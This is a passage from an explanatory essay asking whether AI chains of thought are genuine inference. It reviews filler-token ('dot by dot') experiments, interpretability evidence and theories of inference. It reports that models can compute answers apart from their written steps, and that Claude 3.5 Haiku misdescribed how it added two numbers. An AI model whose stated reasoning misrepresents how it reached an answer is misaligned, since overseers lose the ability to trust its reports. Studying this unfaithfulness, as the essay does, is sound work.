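Written steps can also affect an answer regardless of their content. Each token a model writes lets it do more calculation before it answers, whatever the token is. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) demonstrated this with small networks in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. One task was to decide whether a list contained any three items whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every position, as those of 15, 75 and 20 do. The networks couldn't solve it when they had to answer at once. With a row of dots before the answer, they reached 100 per cent accuracy on this task and 94 per cent on a second. They learned to use the dots only after training on worked solutions whose steps could all be done in parallel. The commercial models of the time gained nothing from dots.

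Brauer and colleagues found that two large open models do gain from the dots, without special training. With dots, DeepSeek V3's score on small systems of equations rose from 31 to 61 per cent. On sums of atomic numbers, such as tungsten plus carbon, it rose only from 21 to 24 per cent, but the researchers could follow the calculation in the model's internal activity. The first atomic number tended to show up at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing. In a simpler task with one fact and one given number, the researchers copied the activity at the dots from one question into another, and the model then gave the first question's answer in 13 per cent of cases.

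A model that can add 74 and 6 while writing only dots could also add them without using the sentences it writes, and reading steps 1 to 4 would not rule this out. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones and found that it did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati compares a chain of thought to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models can even do better after training on invalid or nonsensical chains. In Barman and colleagues' tests, most of the correct five-digit sums came without correct execution of the written rule.

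There is also evidence that written steps do more than dots. According to Pfau and colleagues, dots let a network do more calculations side by side, whereas in a chain each calculation can start from the result of the one before. Some problems need such a chain, such as tracking the order of a row of cups through a very long series of shuffles. If a model can solve these problems only by writing down the order after each shuffle, it is using what it wrote. Brauer and colleagues found that when DeepSeek V3 was given dots, the intermediate results were spread out in much the same order as when it answered at once, but when it wrote out steps, each result appeared just before the place where the model wrote it down.

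A model is therefore more likely to depend on its written steps when a problem is long and each stage depends on the one before. It may not need them for the tungsten and carbon example. Most of the experiments used open models weaker than the leading ones, and results may differ for the leading models. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the tests on those models.

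### People who misreport their reasons

People also give reasons that didn't affect their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when explaining the choice, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Kempt and Lavie remark that people, like models, may merely be putting into words what goes on at a lower level.

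A model that misdescribes how it reached a conclusion may still have inferred it, just as a shopper who gives a false explanation of her choice may still have had a reason for it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, may really have added 36 and 59, although it misdescribed its method. But the comparison with people doesn't support the claim that a chain of reasoning is an inference if it reads like one. If people's explanations are poor evidence of how they reached a decision, a model's explanations need independent support too.

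The shoppers were also explaining a choice they had already made, whereas someone doing long division on paper uses each remainder she writes to find the next digit. Millière and Buckner point out that when people work this way, each written step is a key part of the input to the next, and that this needn't be true of a reasoning model. A model's chain of reasoning is comparable to long division only where changing a step changes what follows in the right way.

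### Who would be inferring

Even if the answer depends on the steps, it isn't obvious what did the inferring. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, distinguish a model's lasting weights from its activations, the temporary states that arise as it processes text. They look for representations of the world in the activations, but they think questions about dispositions to act mainly concern the chatbot that developers build on top of the model.

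The weights are a poor candidate for the reasoner. One set of weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, and one conversation may reach the answer 80 while another reaches 86. If the weights were the reasoner, the same reasoner would accept both answers. The weights are more like the abilities and background knowledge that a person brings to a problem.

A better candidate is a running instance, which is those weights processing one context. It starts from the question, produces the steps, and can retract step 2 without affecting any other conversation. But it is hard to say where one instance ends and another begins, because a developer could stop the chain after step 3 and have a different model write step 4 from the text alone. The second model would be like a mathematician who finishes a proof from a dead colleague's notes, drawing the conclusion herself but from premises he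 worked out.

A chain of thought also has a character, the one who seems to be speaking in "Let me check". A novelist may decide that the butler did it and then invent clues from which her detective infers it. The detective's inference is part of the story, and nobody actually made it. The character's inference in a chain of thought is likewise only part of the story when the answer doesn't depend on the written steps. When changing step 1 changes the answer, the step has affected the answer in the running instance, not just in the story.

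### Three verdicts on one chain

Suppose the worked chain passes the tests, so that changing 74 to 73 makes the answer 79 and deleting step 3 makes it 86. Theories of inference still disagree about whether the chain is inference by the model.

Boghossian would count step 4 as an inference only if the model takes the earlier steps to support 80 and concludes 80 for that reason. The word "so" seems to express this, but the model could probably omit it and still answer 80. Any taking would therefore have to be an internal state of the model, perhaps something like Shea's feeling of reliability, which the text wouldn't reveal.

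Step 3 is more promising because it is explicitly about support and affects the answer. But once the model has written "that doesn't follow", the remark is one more sentence in the context, like those in Achilles' notebook. The model still has to get from the remark to dropping the 12. So the takings can't all be in the text, and finding the rest would mean looking inside the model. In any case, Boghossian would deny that the model is inferring, since he doesn't think machines are responsible for their reasoning.

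Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would ask whether the model reaches 80 by a rule that responds to the structure of the steps, whatever the steps are about. They don't need step 3 to contain a taking. To test for such a rule, researchers could replace tungsten with an invented element, zorbium, and give it the number 31. If the model answered 37, and did equally well with other names and numbers, that would be evidence of the rule. The researchers would also have to show that the model's internal states have parts like those of the sentences it writes.

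The two theories disagree about step 2. Boghossian could call it a bad inference if the model wrongly took carbon's mass number to determine its atomic number. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say the model had only associated carbon with 12, unless it also represented the two numbers as equal, because no rule of logic leads from one number to the other.

On Brandom's account, the chain is a series of commitments. In step 2 the model takes on a commitment it isn't entitled to, in step 3 it withdraws that commitment, and in step 4 it takes on a new one that a chemist could challenge. Someone has to keep score of these commitments. A user who reads the chain can later hold the model to the claim that carbon has 6 protons, but if the developer hides the chain, outsiders can hold the model only to its answer. So whether the steps count as inference could depend on who can read them, which would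 make no difference on Boghossian's account or on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's.

The accounts would also differ if the chain failed the tests. Suppose changing 74 to 73 left the answer at 80, and the model hadn't corrected the number. A scorekeeper could still hold the model to what follows from its steps, just as a teacher can hold a student to her working even if she got the answer from a friend. On the other two theories, the model would not have inferred 80 from step 1.
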